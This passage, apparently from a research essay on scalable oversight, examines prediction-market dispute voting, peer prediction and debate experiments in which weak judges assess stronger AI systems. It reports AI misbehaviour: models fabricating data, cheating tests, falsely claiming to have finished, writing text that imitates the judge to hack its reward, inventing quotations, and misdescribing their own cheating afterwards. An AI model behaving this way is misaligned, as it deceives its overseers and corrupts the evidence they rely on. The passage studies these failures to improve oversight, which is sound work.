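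Because minority voters are penalized, each voter gains by matching the majority, whatever the facts. This usually produces correct answers, since voters expect others to vote for the truth. But if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early on, an honest voter may vote with them to avoid the penalty.

The suit market later in 2025 failed for a different reason. According to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*, more than $160 million depended on whether the Ukrainian president had worn a suit at an appearance in Europe. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first resolved to "yes" on 1 July, then to "no" after a dispute, and that traders alleged manipulation both times. What he wore was public, but traders disagreed about whether it counted as a suit. More evidence or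 larger stakes would not have settled that. The question's writers could have defined "suit" before anyone placed a bet.

Polymarket often adds such definitions late. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by market creators. When a clarification applied to a request for an answer, 83% of the time it came after the request was created but before anyone proposed an answer. Polymarket creates the request when a market opens, so people may already have bet on the earlier wording.

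UMA's main response was to restrict who may propose answers. *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) gives an initial list of 37 addresses, each with at least 20 proposals in three months and an accuracy above 95%. Their proposals were 99.7% accurate, compared with 85.8% for everyone else's. Accuracy presumably means agreement with the final settlement, in which case a proposer who correctly answered "no" to the question about the minerals deal would have counted as wrong.

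The list took effect in September 2025. According to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. There was no control group, but a large effect is plausible, because Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the disputes they studied came from proposals made too early. The minerals market dispute also began with such a proposal. UMA's token holders, who voted to confirm that proposal, still decide disputes, and anyone may still raise one.

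Disputes have since grown with the number of bets. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal report from May 2026, counts more than 1,150 disputes that year, already more than in all of 2025. The Journal could link at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the previous year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

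These figures show that voters had conflicts of interest, but not that their verdicts were wrong. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. One voter who bet on the disputes he was deciding argued that people without a bet spend five minutes at most on the research. He has a point, since a small voter has little reason to read the rules closely, but a bet gives voters a reason to research how to win as well as what happened.

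In July 2026, Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation. By October, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026), the company was testing a system that can take answers from other data sources as well as UMA. Data feeds work for questions about prices or scores, but they could not determine whether a jacket is part of a suit.

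Liu and colleagues propose keeping the vote and adding a trusted reviewer. After a vote, the winning side's stakes stay locked for a period in which anyone can post a bond and appeal. If the reviewer finds that the vote was wrong, the settlement stands, but the voters on the winning side lose their stakes, which go towards compensating the traders.

Since the liars keep what they gained, even certain detection deters them only if they stand to lose at least as much. Suppose a false settlement could earn somebody up to $1 million and needs 65% of the votes to pass. The voters together then have to stake at least $1 million ÷ 0.65, or about $1.54 million, so that any group large enough to pass it has at least $1 million at risk. A voter may back several markets with the same tokens, but the rules then have to divide the tokens among those markets, because the voter can lose them only once.

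Voters also need a reason to do the research. In a simulation with past Polymarket and UMA data, a reward of at most about $120 per market was enough for 99% of the markets that the rules admitted, under the middle assumption about the cost of checking. Such rewards would be a cheaper way to get careful voters than letting them bet.

The proof assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated vote, that the reviewer is always right, and that each question has a definite answer. The suit market would not meet the last condition. In the minerals case, a reviewer could have read the news and seen that there was no deal. This design therefore still relies on a judge with access to evidence to settle disputes, and the stakes and votes reduce how often that judge is needed.

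### Payment for agreeing with another report

A judge may have no reviewer to consult. Peer prediction methods pay people for their reports by comparing them with other people's, without checking any report against the truth.

The simplest way to pay by comparison is to give two clinicians a dollar each if their answers about a patient's file match. Suppose that 5% of files describe a relapse and that each clinician, reading alone, gets any file right 90% of the time. Relapses are so rare that most apparent ones are misreadings, so a clinician who thinks she sees a relapse should expect the other to see one only 36% of the time. She is therefore more likely to earn the dollar by saying "no relapse".

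Peer prediction instead pays her for the forecast that her answer implies. The judge, who knows the figures above, treats "relapse" as a forecast that the other clinician will say "relapse" with probability 0.36, and "no relapse" as a forecast of 0.10. The judge then scores the forecast against the other clinician's answer, using the proper scoring rule 1 − (p − outcome)². A clinician who saw a relapse expects a score of 0.77 if she reports it and 0.71 if she does not. Honesty is her best choice if the other clinician is also honest.

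If both clinicians agree to say "no relapse" about every file without opening any, each scores 0.99, while honest clinicians average 0.89. The scheme therefore has at least two stable outcomes, and clinicians score higher in the one where nobody reads the files.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models. One model answers a question, and its score is how much that answer helps a second model, called the expert, predict a third model's answer. An answer that is the same for every question doesn't help the expert, so the two clinicians' trick would score zero. The method needs only weak supervision and no known correct answers. The paper reports that the method is effective and resists deception by strong models, which could exploit an evaluator that graded their answers directly.

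But a shared mistake is as useful for prediction as a shared truth. If two models misread "lost to follow-up" in the same way, one model's wrong answer is a very good predictor of the other's. The models could also coordinate on something irrelevant, for example by reporting a relapse whenever a patient's number is even. Each answer would then be perfectly predictable from the other but give no information about the drug. Models' errors may also be more alike than clinicians' errors, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, and copies of one model can settle on the same irrelevant rule without communicating.

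Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market on the same principle. Participants state probabilities one after another, and each can see the earlier ones. After every report, the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. Most participants then receive a payment that depends on the final prediction q. A participant who said p receives

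q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is highest when p equals q. This is the penalty from Hubinger's market making with the sign reversed, and with another participant's prediction in place of the judge's final belief.

The scheme relies on the last participant knowing more than the earlier ones. Suppose an earlier participant thinks the drug has a 70% chance of halving relapse and expects later evidence to move a well-informed person to either 90% or 50%, with equal probability. The participant's expected payment depends on the last participant's report, q, only through its average, which is 70%, so the best report is 70%. The same holds for any later evidence, because people who reason consistently cannot expect it to move them in a particular direction.

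If the later participants have no evidence of their own and copy what they see, a participant who believes the probability is 0.7 can report 0.9, and the market will close at 0.9.

| Report by someone who believes 0.7 | Later participants have independent evidence (average q = 0.7) | Later participants copy the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.76 | −0.33 |

Exaggeration is profitable when too little new, independent information comes later. The scheme therefore needs participants with independent information, and it does not pay the last few by the final prediction. In the drug trial, a second debater who has read the same 400 files adds very little independent evidence, while a clinician who had treated some of the dropouts would add more.

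There is little evidence on how well self-resolving markets work with real people. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes a market on whether published studies would replicate. Its prices correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, and when replications took too long, the organisers paid people according to the final prices. The review does not count this as a test of self-resolving markets, because the participants thought that real outcomes would decide their payments. It also argues that an ordinary market that settles at its own final price is a bubble, because no underlying value ties the price to the facts. The design by Srinivasan and colleagues tries to create that tie by using later participants' information.

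### When the stake is reward

An AI system in training has no money, so its stake is an amount of reward that the developers subtract when they judge a claim to be false. The developers can set any stake they like, so the honest side can't be too poor to take part, as a human bettor might be.

However, training uses the rewards a system actually receives, so the system learns slowly from rare penalties. With a stake of 99 and re-runs of 1% of reports, lying and honesty earn the same average reward. But there is a 37% chance that a system will tell 100 lies without a single re-run, and training will have reinforced all of them. With a stake of 1 and re-runs of half the reports, the chance that even ten lies all escape a re-run is about one in a thousand. Developers would do better to re-run reports often early in training and less often later. If they limit rewards to the range from −1 to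 1, as the earlier definition of debate does, the stake can be at most 1, so with a gain of 1 from lying they have to re-run at least half the reports.

The penalty also has to come during training. Re-running the agent's code can provide it in time, but a second trial of the drug would finish too late. Developers who want to train on claims about the drug now therefore have to settle them by a verdict, a vote or another model's report, and each of these can reward a convincing falsehood.

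False alarms also teach the system to avoid definite claims if an honest report loses 0.10 on average and declining to make a claim loses nothing. The developers can prevent this by rewarding each report that survives with more than 0.10, but a false report that survives gets the same reward, so they need to check a larger share of reports.

The deterrence condition also requires the developers to know G. If the system cares only about its reward, G is the reward they give for an accepted report. If it has picked up some other aim that a false report would serve, the gain could exceed any stake, as it can for a UMA voter with a large bet on the outcome. Once training ends, the system has no reward left to lose, but it keeps the habits it learned. These may include treating reports that developers can re-run differently from those they cannot. In the drug trial, it could learn to report its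 code's output accurately but still miscount the dropouts.

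## Experiments with judges who lack the evidence

Training on a judge's verdicts works only if the judge is usually right. Researchers have tested how well judges do by asking them questions with known answers while withholding some or all of the evidence. In the 2018 experiment with digit images, the judge was a neural network and nobody argued in words. The 2019–20 debates between people exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments. In most later experiments, the judge reads a whole debate and picks a side instead of ruling on one small point, so we learn whether hearing both sides helps, but little about the protocols that narrow a dispute.

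### Debates about a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. For each question, two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers, one of them correct. The 19 participants, most from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew that those words were in the story. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

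The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. They assigned the adviser to argue for the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, without telling the judge which. In the drug case, the judge would hear only from the agent, without knowing whether it had been assigned to defend a false count.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers estimate that even someone who knew the story would be right only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were ambiguous. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. In earlier experiments on the same kind of question, debates of one or two turns had not made judges significantly more accurate, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

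Quotations can't fully explain debate's advantage, because consultants quoted more per round than debaters did. Michael and colleagues suspect that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Mistakes in debates had other causes, such as the honest debater failing to use important evidence (46%) or the judge stopping after a single round (25%).

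When GPT-4 argued in place of people, judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did. It was also less able to mislead judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a person did. The comparison is imperfect because the team added consultancy partway through and the participants changed over the months.

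Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a better result with AI debaters on the same set of questions. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the team told judges to trust only verified ones. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. The team trained 30 people, kept the 21 who agreed most with each other and explained their decisions well, and collected 953 judgments in the final test.

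| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This is encouraging because training would also make debaters more persuasive. However, developers had already trained all these models to be honest, and the researchers don't know whether the result would hold for a deceptive one. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate did not change their accuracy.

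Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different story that makes its answer correct. In the drug trial, a similar tool could confirm that a sentence appears in patient 117's file, but the file would contain nothing to quote about a relapse after the last entry.

### What the comparison with consultancy measures

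Consultancy is easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that debate's advantage over it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Letting the adviser choose its own answer has the opposite problem. Current models usually choose correctly, so a judge who believed everything they said would look very accurate without providing any oversight.

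One paper proposes measuring how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth. If a judge gives a probability of 0.8 to the true answer when the system argues for it, and 0.6 to the false answer when the system argues for that, the measure is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The paper tests this on 100 school mathematics questions, giving some of the debaters a calculator that the judge did not have. Debate gave the truth the largest advantage, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone.

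The older results can be read this way too. Dishonest human consultants convinced the judge 40% of the time in the story experiment. If half the consultants were honest, an overall accuracy of 74% means that the honest ones succeeded about 88% of the time. A consultant who gets a reward of 1 for convincing the judge therefore earns an average of 0.88 for telling the truth and 0.40 for lying, while a debater earns 0.84 and 0.16. The ten-point difference in accuracy is therefore some evidence about incentives, but it doesn't predict how accurate a judge would be with an ordinary AI assistant.

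### Judges who already hold an opinion

Judges of the stories almost always began close to 50%, but people often have strong views about medical claims before they hear any argument. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on such claims, using 121 about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptical. Two copies of GPT-4o, which had the relevant sources, argued for three rounds, citing those sources and answering the judge's questions.

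Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate's advantage was 15 points for mainstream judges but only about five for sceptical ones, which is small enough to be chance. Consultancy did the most damage when judges who were right at first met a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, and only 49% of those judges were still right at the end.

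This is the closest of these experiments to the drug trial, because the claims were empirical and the judges could not repeat the research. But the correct answer was whatever the journal articles supported, so a judge who followed a mistaken article would have counted as right.

A larger study from October 2026 found a bigger gain from debate but a lower final accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 507 people judged statements about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. The researchers led about half of the participants to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters had no documents that the judges lacked, so the judges could rely only on the arguments and their own knowledge.

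Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (from 38 to 53 of 92 judges) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Debate clearly moved judges in the right direction, but they were choosing between two statements and the margin of error on the final figure is about ten points, so they may have ended up no better than chance. Combining several judges' verdicts gave higher accuracy after the debate, at 62.5% for majority votes (up from 43.1%) and 65.3% for votes weighted by confidence (up from 45.8%). Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy further.

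The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The first two models evidently knew most of the answers already, so we can learn little from their scores about judges who lack the evidence.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

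A judge may also have all the evidence and still be too weak to use it. Elasky and colleagues tested this case with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, showing the judge the full problem and the proposed answer. In the baseline, a single adviser defended an answer it had chosen itself, so it was not forced to lie, as advisers sometimes were in older consultancy experiments. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which combines how well a judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. A critic helped three of the five judges, raising their macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points.

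The researchers also read samples of the verdicts to see how the judges reached them. In the three successful pairs, the judge checked the answer itself in at least 78% of its correct verdicts, with or without a critic. One of the other judges, gpt-oss-20B, did so in 67–82% of correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. Adding a critic can therefore make a judge less likely to check answers itself.

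Judges benefited from objections they could test, such as an input on which the program fails. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Verdicts with and without later rebuttals agreed 94–99% of the time in the successful pairs. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, rewritten in June 2026 to include mathematics questions) concludes that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability. In the drug case, an able judge could test the claim that the agent's code drops twelve patients, but no judge, however able, could test a claim about a file it can't open.

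### Disagreements the researchers did not assign

In most of these experiments, the researchers tell one side to defend a false answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead used only questions on which two strong models had independently given different answers, one of them right, which left 620 graduate-level questions. In one version the models debated, each defending its first answer for five turns. In the other, called disagreement resolution, they looked for the crux, the point on which their disagreement depended, and could switch to the other model's answer. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker models.

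| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge, after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge, after two separate arguments with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Judge, after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always the first answer of the stronger model in each pair | 64.6% |

After a debate, the judges did about as well as guessing between the two answers. Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. But a judge who knew which model was stronger and always believed it would have done better than judges using either method.

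The judges also did very little judging, since the two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the models agreed on the truth, and in more than a third of cases they didn't. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to be honest, and say that a dishonest one would be a problem for either method. With stronger judges, debate beat resolution by about three points.

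Two honest analysts of the drug trial would probably find the twelve dropouts quickly by talking to each other. If neither knew anything about what happened to the dropouts later, they might still agree on a figure, and a judge like GPT-4o-mini would accept it.

### Whether judges knew when they were right

A verdict is more useful if the judge's confidence shows how far to trust it. Michael and colleagues scored judges with a proper scoring rule, the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. At the start, a judge who says 50% scores −1, and one who says 95% scores −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so the consultancy judges would have done better on average by saying 50% at the start.

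The researchers also calculated calibration error by sorting final judgments into ten-point bands of confidence and averaging the gap between stated confidence and the share of judgments that were correct. The error was 0.11 for human debates and 0.17 for human consultancies.

Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, on which lower is better and a judge who always says 50% gets 0.25. Debate judges scored 0.231, clearly better than consultancy judges' 0.335 but only slightly better than always saying 50%. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

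The studies also give figures for the most confident judges, though they chose different thresholds.

| Study | What the judge had to go on | Confidence of at least | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 75% | 94% |
| Michael and colleagues | Verified quotations | 95% | 88% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Arguments only | 85% | 75% |

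In the first row, the confident judgments made up 65% of the total. If overall accuracy was 88%, the less confident ones were right about 77% of the time, so these judges were underconfident. They had also spent weeks practising, whereas each judge in the last row saw one debate, so some of the difference between the rows is probably due to training rather than the quotations.

AI judges need more correction. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident probabilities when asked for them directly. It also agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Training it on human judgments, mostly a by-product of the story experiments, improved both its accuracy and its calibration. No comparable collection of judged debates with known answers appears to have been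 published for disputes about trials.

Jiang and colleagues measured the confidence of the arguing models instead of the judge's. They treated "high confidence" as a probability of 0.75, so a model that is highly confident and wrong gets a Brier score of 0.56. When models kept or adopted a wrong answer, their average scores were between 0.41 and 0.55, which means they were usually highly confident. This fits the overconfidence of debaters who bet on winning, and it means a judge can't use the experts' confidence to spot a false agreement.

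### Use in training and in production

Almost all of these studies use debate only to help a judge decide. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind instead trained a capable model on the verdicts. A weaker model judged each solution eight times, and the share of favourable verdicts became the reward. Accuracy on new mathematics problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with training on the known answers. The critic therefore recovered about two percentage points, or 45% of the accuracy lost by not training on the known answers.

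The more important difference came later in training, when accuracy held up with a critic but declined without one as the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training without a critic, almost all the model's solutions contained text made to look as if it came from the judge or a critic. Developers who can't check answers would not know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak accuracy is very useful to them.

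When the researchers made the judge even weaker, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution it was criticising. The judge was easily swayed even though it had the solution in front of it. A quotation checker like the one Khan and colleagues used would have caught the invented quotations with little effort, but not false claims about the mathematics. The researchers say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks where nobody can verify the answer.

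That experiment came closest to real use, but it was still research on problems with known answers. As of October 2026, leading companies had not documented any use of debate in production, although they don't publish everything about their training. Ordinary practice seems to be simpler. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that people there now have no real choice but to ask one copy of a model to read another's output. The copy that reads the output resembles the critic in a debate, but it isn't rewarded for finding errors.

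### The experiment that nobody can repeat

No study described here tests a judge on the result of an experiment that cannot be repeated, and no other debate study published up to late 2026 seems to either, though a small one could easily have been missed. This is because researchers need to know the right answer to score the judge, so they choose questions with an answer available, for example from the person who wrote the question or from a set of test programs.

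Evaluators of AI research agents have mostly let the judge repeat the work instead. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which examines agents on 100 research tasks, the AI judge gets the same computing environment as the agent and re-runs suspicious calculations that take little compute. Its designers argue that many faults, such as test data leaking into training or results from made-up data, show up only when someone recalculates a number. The judge must also give line numbers and exact values for its claims, and an automatic checker rejects vague reports. These checks are possible because the agent's experiments are computations.

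The hidden stories are a better model of a trial, but a trial's data can come from an unlucky sample, whereas everything true about a story is in its text.

Researchers could get closer to the case where the judge cannot repeat the experiment by using old trials that a much larger trial later confirmed or overturned. Debaters would see the first trial's files, the judge would see only what the debaters chose to show, and the larger trial's result would be treated as the correct answer. The models must not have read about that result in training, so it would probably have to be still unpublished. Researchers could then count separately how often the judge was wrong about the files and how often the judge was right about the files but wrong about the drug.

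## Which claims still need a repeated check

Irving and colleagues pointed out that debate cannot settle how a hidden coin landed. Once somebody shows the coin, the judge can see the answer without a debate. Claims about the drug fall between these two cases. The debaters can show the judge what the clinics recorded about 400 patients, but nobody can yet show what will happen to the next 400.

How much a judge has to observe again depends on the claim. Barnes and colleagues dropped the slinky question because nobody could explain what the videos showed, but a judge can settle it without debate by watching a video, or by filming another slinky if they distrust the video. The trial also offers an observed result without a full explanation, but a judge who distrusts that result would need 400 new patients and three years to check it.

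### Frequencies and single events

Debate can settle most disputes about what happened in the trial. Suppose the debaters establish that 32 of the 200 patients on the drug relapsed, against 40 on the placebo. The difference is four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.5 to 11.5 points, so a drug with no effect could easily have produced it. If the agent's count of 20 had been right, the interval would have run from about 3 to 17 points. The argument over the twelve dropouts therefore decides whether the trial is good evidence that the drug works at all. But once the count is settled at 32, further argument about the files cannot narrow the interval, which would require more patients.

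For a single event, such as whether one patient will relapse this year, debaters can settle what is in her file and argue about which earlier patients she resembles. If 16% of all patients on the drug relapsed, but 30% of those with a previous relapse did, using the second group nearly doubles her estimated risk. Her own outcome will not show which group was the right one to use.

The judge can test the forecaster instead. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on research results published after the models' training data ends, and on sets of correlated events, to see whether the agents combine evidence correctly. A good record on several hundred forecasts is a reason to trust the next one if it resembles the others. There is no such record for the first use of a new type of drug in people, so the judge should treat a probability supported only by argument as an informed opinion.

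### Invented, mislabelled and selected data

A debater can catch careless inventions with arithmetic. If 20 patients each rate their pain with a whole number, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, describe this test and the program statcheck, which recalculated about 250,000 p-values (the usual measure of statistical significance) and found an inconsistency in about half of the papers. Such tests only compare reported numbers with each other. If an agent invents a consistent set of patient files, a critic who reads the same files finds nothing wrong, so somebody has to go back to the clinics or the patients.

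AI agents sometimes invent data, particularly when they cannot complete a task honestly. In several tasks in *PRBench* (2026), which tests agents on reproducing physics papers, the agent wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors, and then filled the output files with rough approximations or values typed in by hand. The files had the right format, so the invention was hard to detect from them alone. In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), AI research systems fabricated or misrepresented results in 34.2% of 231 runs on tasks they could not honestly complete. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

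These tests deliberately create the temptation, so their rates do not carry over to ordinary research. In ordinary papers, a wrong number often has a real source. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had nine AI agents each write papers on 15 open research problems, and an AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run. In the drug trial, an agent might similarly report 20 relapses when 20 is the count for the first year only, and a critic who searches the files for "20" would find it. That kind of search accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers, so the critic has to check which run produced the figure.

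An agent can also mislead with correctly labelled numbers by choosing which ones to report. If a drug does nothing and the agent compares 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. A critic with the full log can point to the other 19. Without the log, the judge can test the chosen outcome on new patients, where a lucky result will usually disappear. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 case study in which agents did many near-identical training runs and submitted the best one for each data set. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared when this out-of-scope selection was removed.

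Cheating rates vary greatly from one AI system to another. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents assignments that called for independent work and left clues to a shortcut. Average cheating rates across ten categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In the task closest to laboratory work, an agent had to design a protein for a manager's assessment, and a leftover log file gave the location of a colleague's designs. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at them, then opened the file in its next step. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports December 2026 results from the security company Gray Swan, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did badly in both tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, compared with 11% in *CheatBench*, so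 the rate also depends on the opportunities that testers provide.

Asking an agent about its conduct is a poor substitute for checking its work. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, every model tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong in less than half of cases. Checkers who can see the underlying work do better. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times. The lead agents, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. The researchers read the raw logs and found no misrepresented experiments in the final papers. The lead agents had dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results.

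### Causes that the data cannot separate

Suppose nobody had run a trial, and the agent had instead compared hospital records for 200 patients who took the drug and 200 who did not. Suppose also that the drug has no effect, and that doctors mostly gave it to mild cases.

| | Took the drug | Did not take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 15 of 150 relapsed | 5 of 50 relapsed |
| Severe cases | 15 of 50 relapsed | 45 of 150 relapsed |
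| All patients | 30 of 200 relapsed | 50 of 200 relapsed |

The drug seems to prevent two-fifths of relapses, although the relapse rate is 10% for mild cases and 30% for severe ones with or without the drug. If the records include severity, the critic can win by comparing patients with equally severe cases. If they don't, the critic can suggest that severity explains the gap, but neither side can show whether it does. Collecting another 400 records in the same way would give the same misleading totals. The judge needs data from a trial that assigns the drug at random.

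A judge who assumes nothing about the missing outcomes can still set limits on the drug's effect. If all 400 patients had taken the drug, between 30 and 230 would have relapsed, because the 200 who did not take it might all have stayed well or all relapsed. If none had taken it, between 50 and 250 would have relapsed. The drug could therefore have prevented as many as 220 relapses or caused as many as 180. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record format for AI systems that takes a similar approach to causal claims. The system first checks whether its declared evidence is enough to estimate the effect. If it isn't, the system gives limits or requests a particular observation. In the paper's example, a prediction model is confident about a flood rescue plan even though its own scores show that it has little relevant data, so the system holds the plan and requests a drone observation.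 Chang and Chang have not yet tested the scheme.

Even in a randomised trial, where the drug is assigned by chance, patients decide whether to stop taking it. An analysis that leaves out those who stopped compares groups that may differ in ways nobody recorded.

### Evidence that is finely balanced

When studies split 50 to 49, a judge who relies on the vote count has to read nearly all of them, and protocols that demand stable arguments reward neither side. The judge can still find out how much the conclusion depends on the analyst.

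The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE, a US-funded programme in which 865 researchers tested claims from social and behavioural science papers. For 100 of the papers, at least five analysts each tested the same question on the same data using their own methods. 34% of the new analyses gave nearly the same effect as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper. Another 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite.

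AI agents could do such re-analyses cheaply, although copies of one model may all make the same choices. If independent analysts disagree, adding more analysts will mostly confirm that the data are ambiguous. New data will help more, especially if the debaters have identified why the analysts disagree. If the disagreement is over how to handle dropouts, a second trial should spend its money on following up patients who leave, since enrolling more patients would reproduce the ambiguity.

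### Errors that every judge shares

In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Leading physicists judging a debate in 1880 would probably have sided with the aether's defenders, and a larger panel would have done so with more confidence. Bowkis and colleagues use this history to illustrate how a whole field can misjudge a question. Physicists gave up the aether because of Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905.

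*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes handling shared errors without new observations by letting Bob overrule a small fraction ε of human answers. A reader pointed out a problem, using the example of whether a particular computer program ever stops. The answers that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob can overrule every one of them. The same would be true of the drug. If ε is a fraction of all the questions people might answer, Bob can reject every answer that supports the agent, and a true claim loses. In the version with a saved copy of Bob, he sees the question before the copy decides which answers to reject, so he could do this deliberately.

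One respondent suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lowering it a little, but admitted that this was not a great option. Developers would learn how much error they can guard against while still making progress on useful tasks, but not how often people are wrong.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight. A repeated check helps with such errors only if it doesn't depend on the same judgement. If doctors everywhere mistake a side effect of the drug for a relapse, a second trial that relies on their diagnoses will repeat the mistake. A blood test that distinguishes the two would expose it.

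### How well people predict replications

Researchers have tested how well people can predict, without new data, whether published findings will replicate. In 2015, Dreber and colleagues set up markets on 44 psychology studies that other teams were about to repeat. Researchers traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated, so the price served as a probability. The final price was on the right side of 50% for 71% of the 41 replications with results. In 2021, Gordon and colleagues pooled four projects of this kind, covering 103 findings, and found that market prices predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time.

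These rates are less impressive than they look. According to The New York Times (2026), a project that repeated studies from 100 psychology papers matched the original results 39% of the time, so someone who always predicted failure would have been right about 61% of the time.

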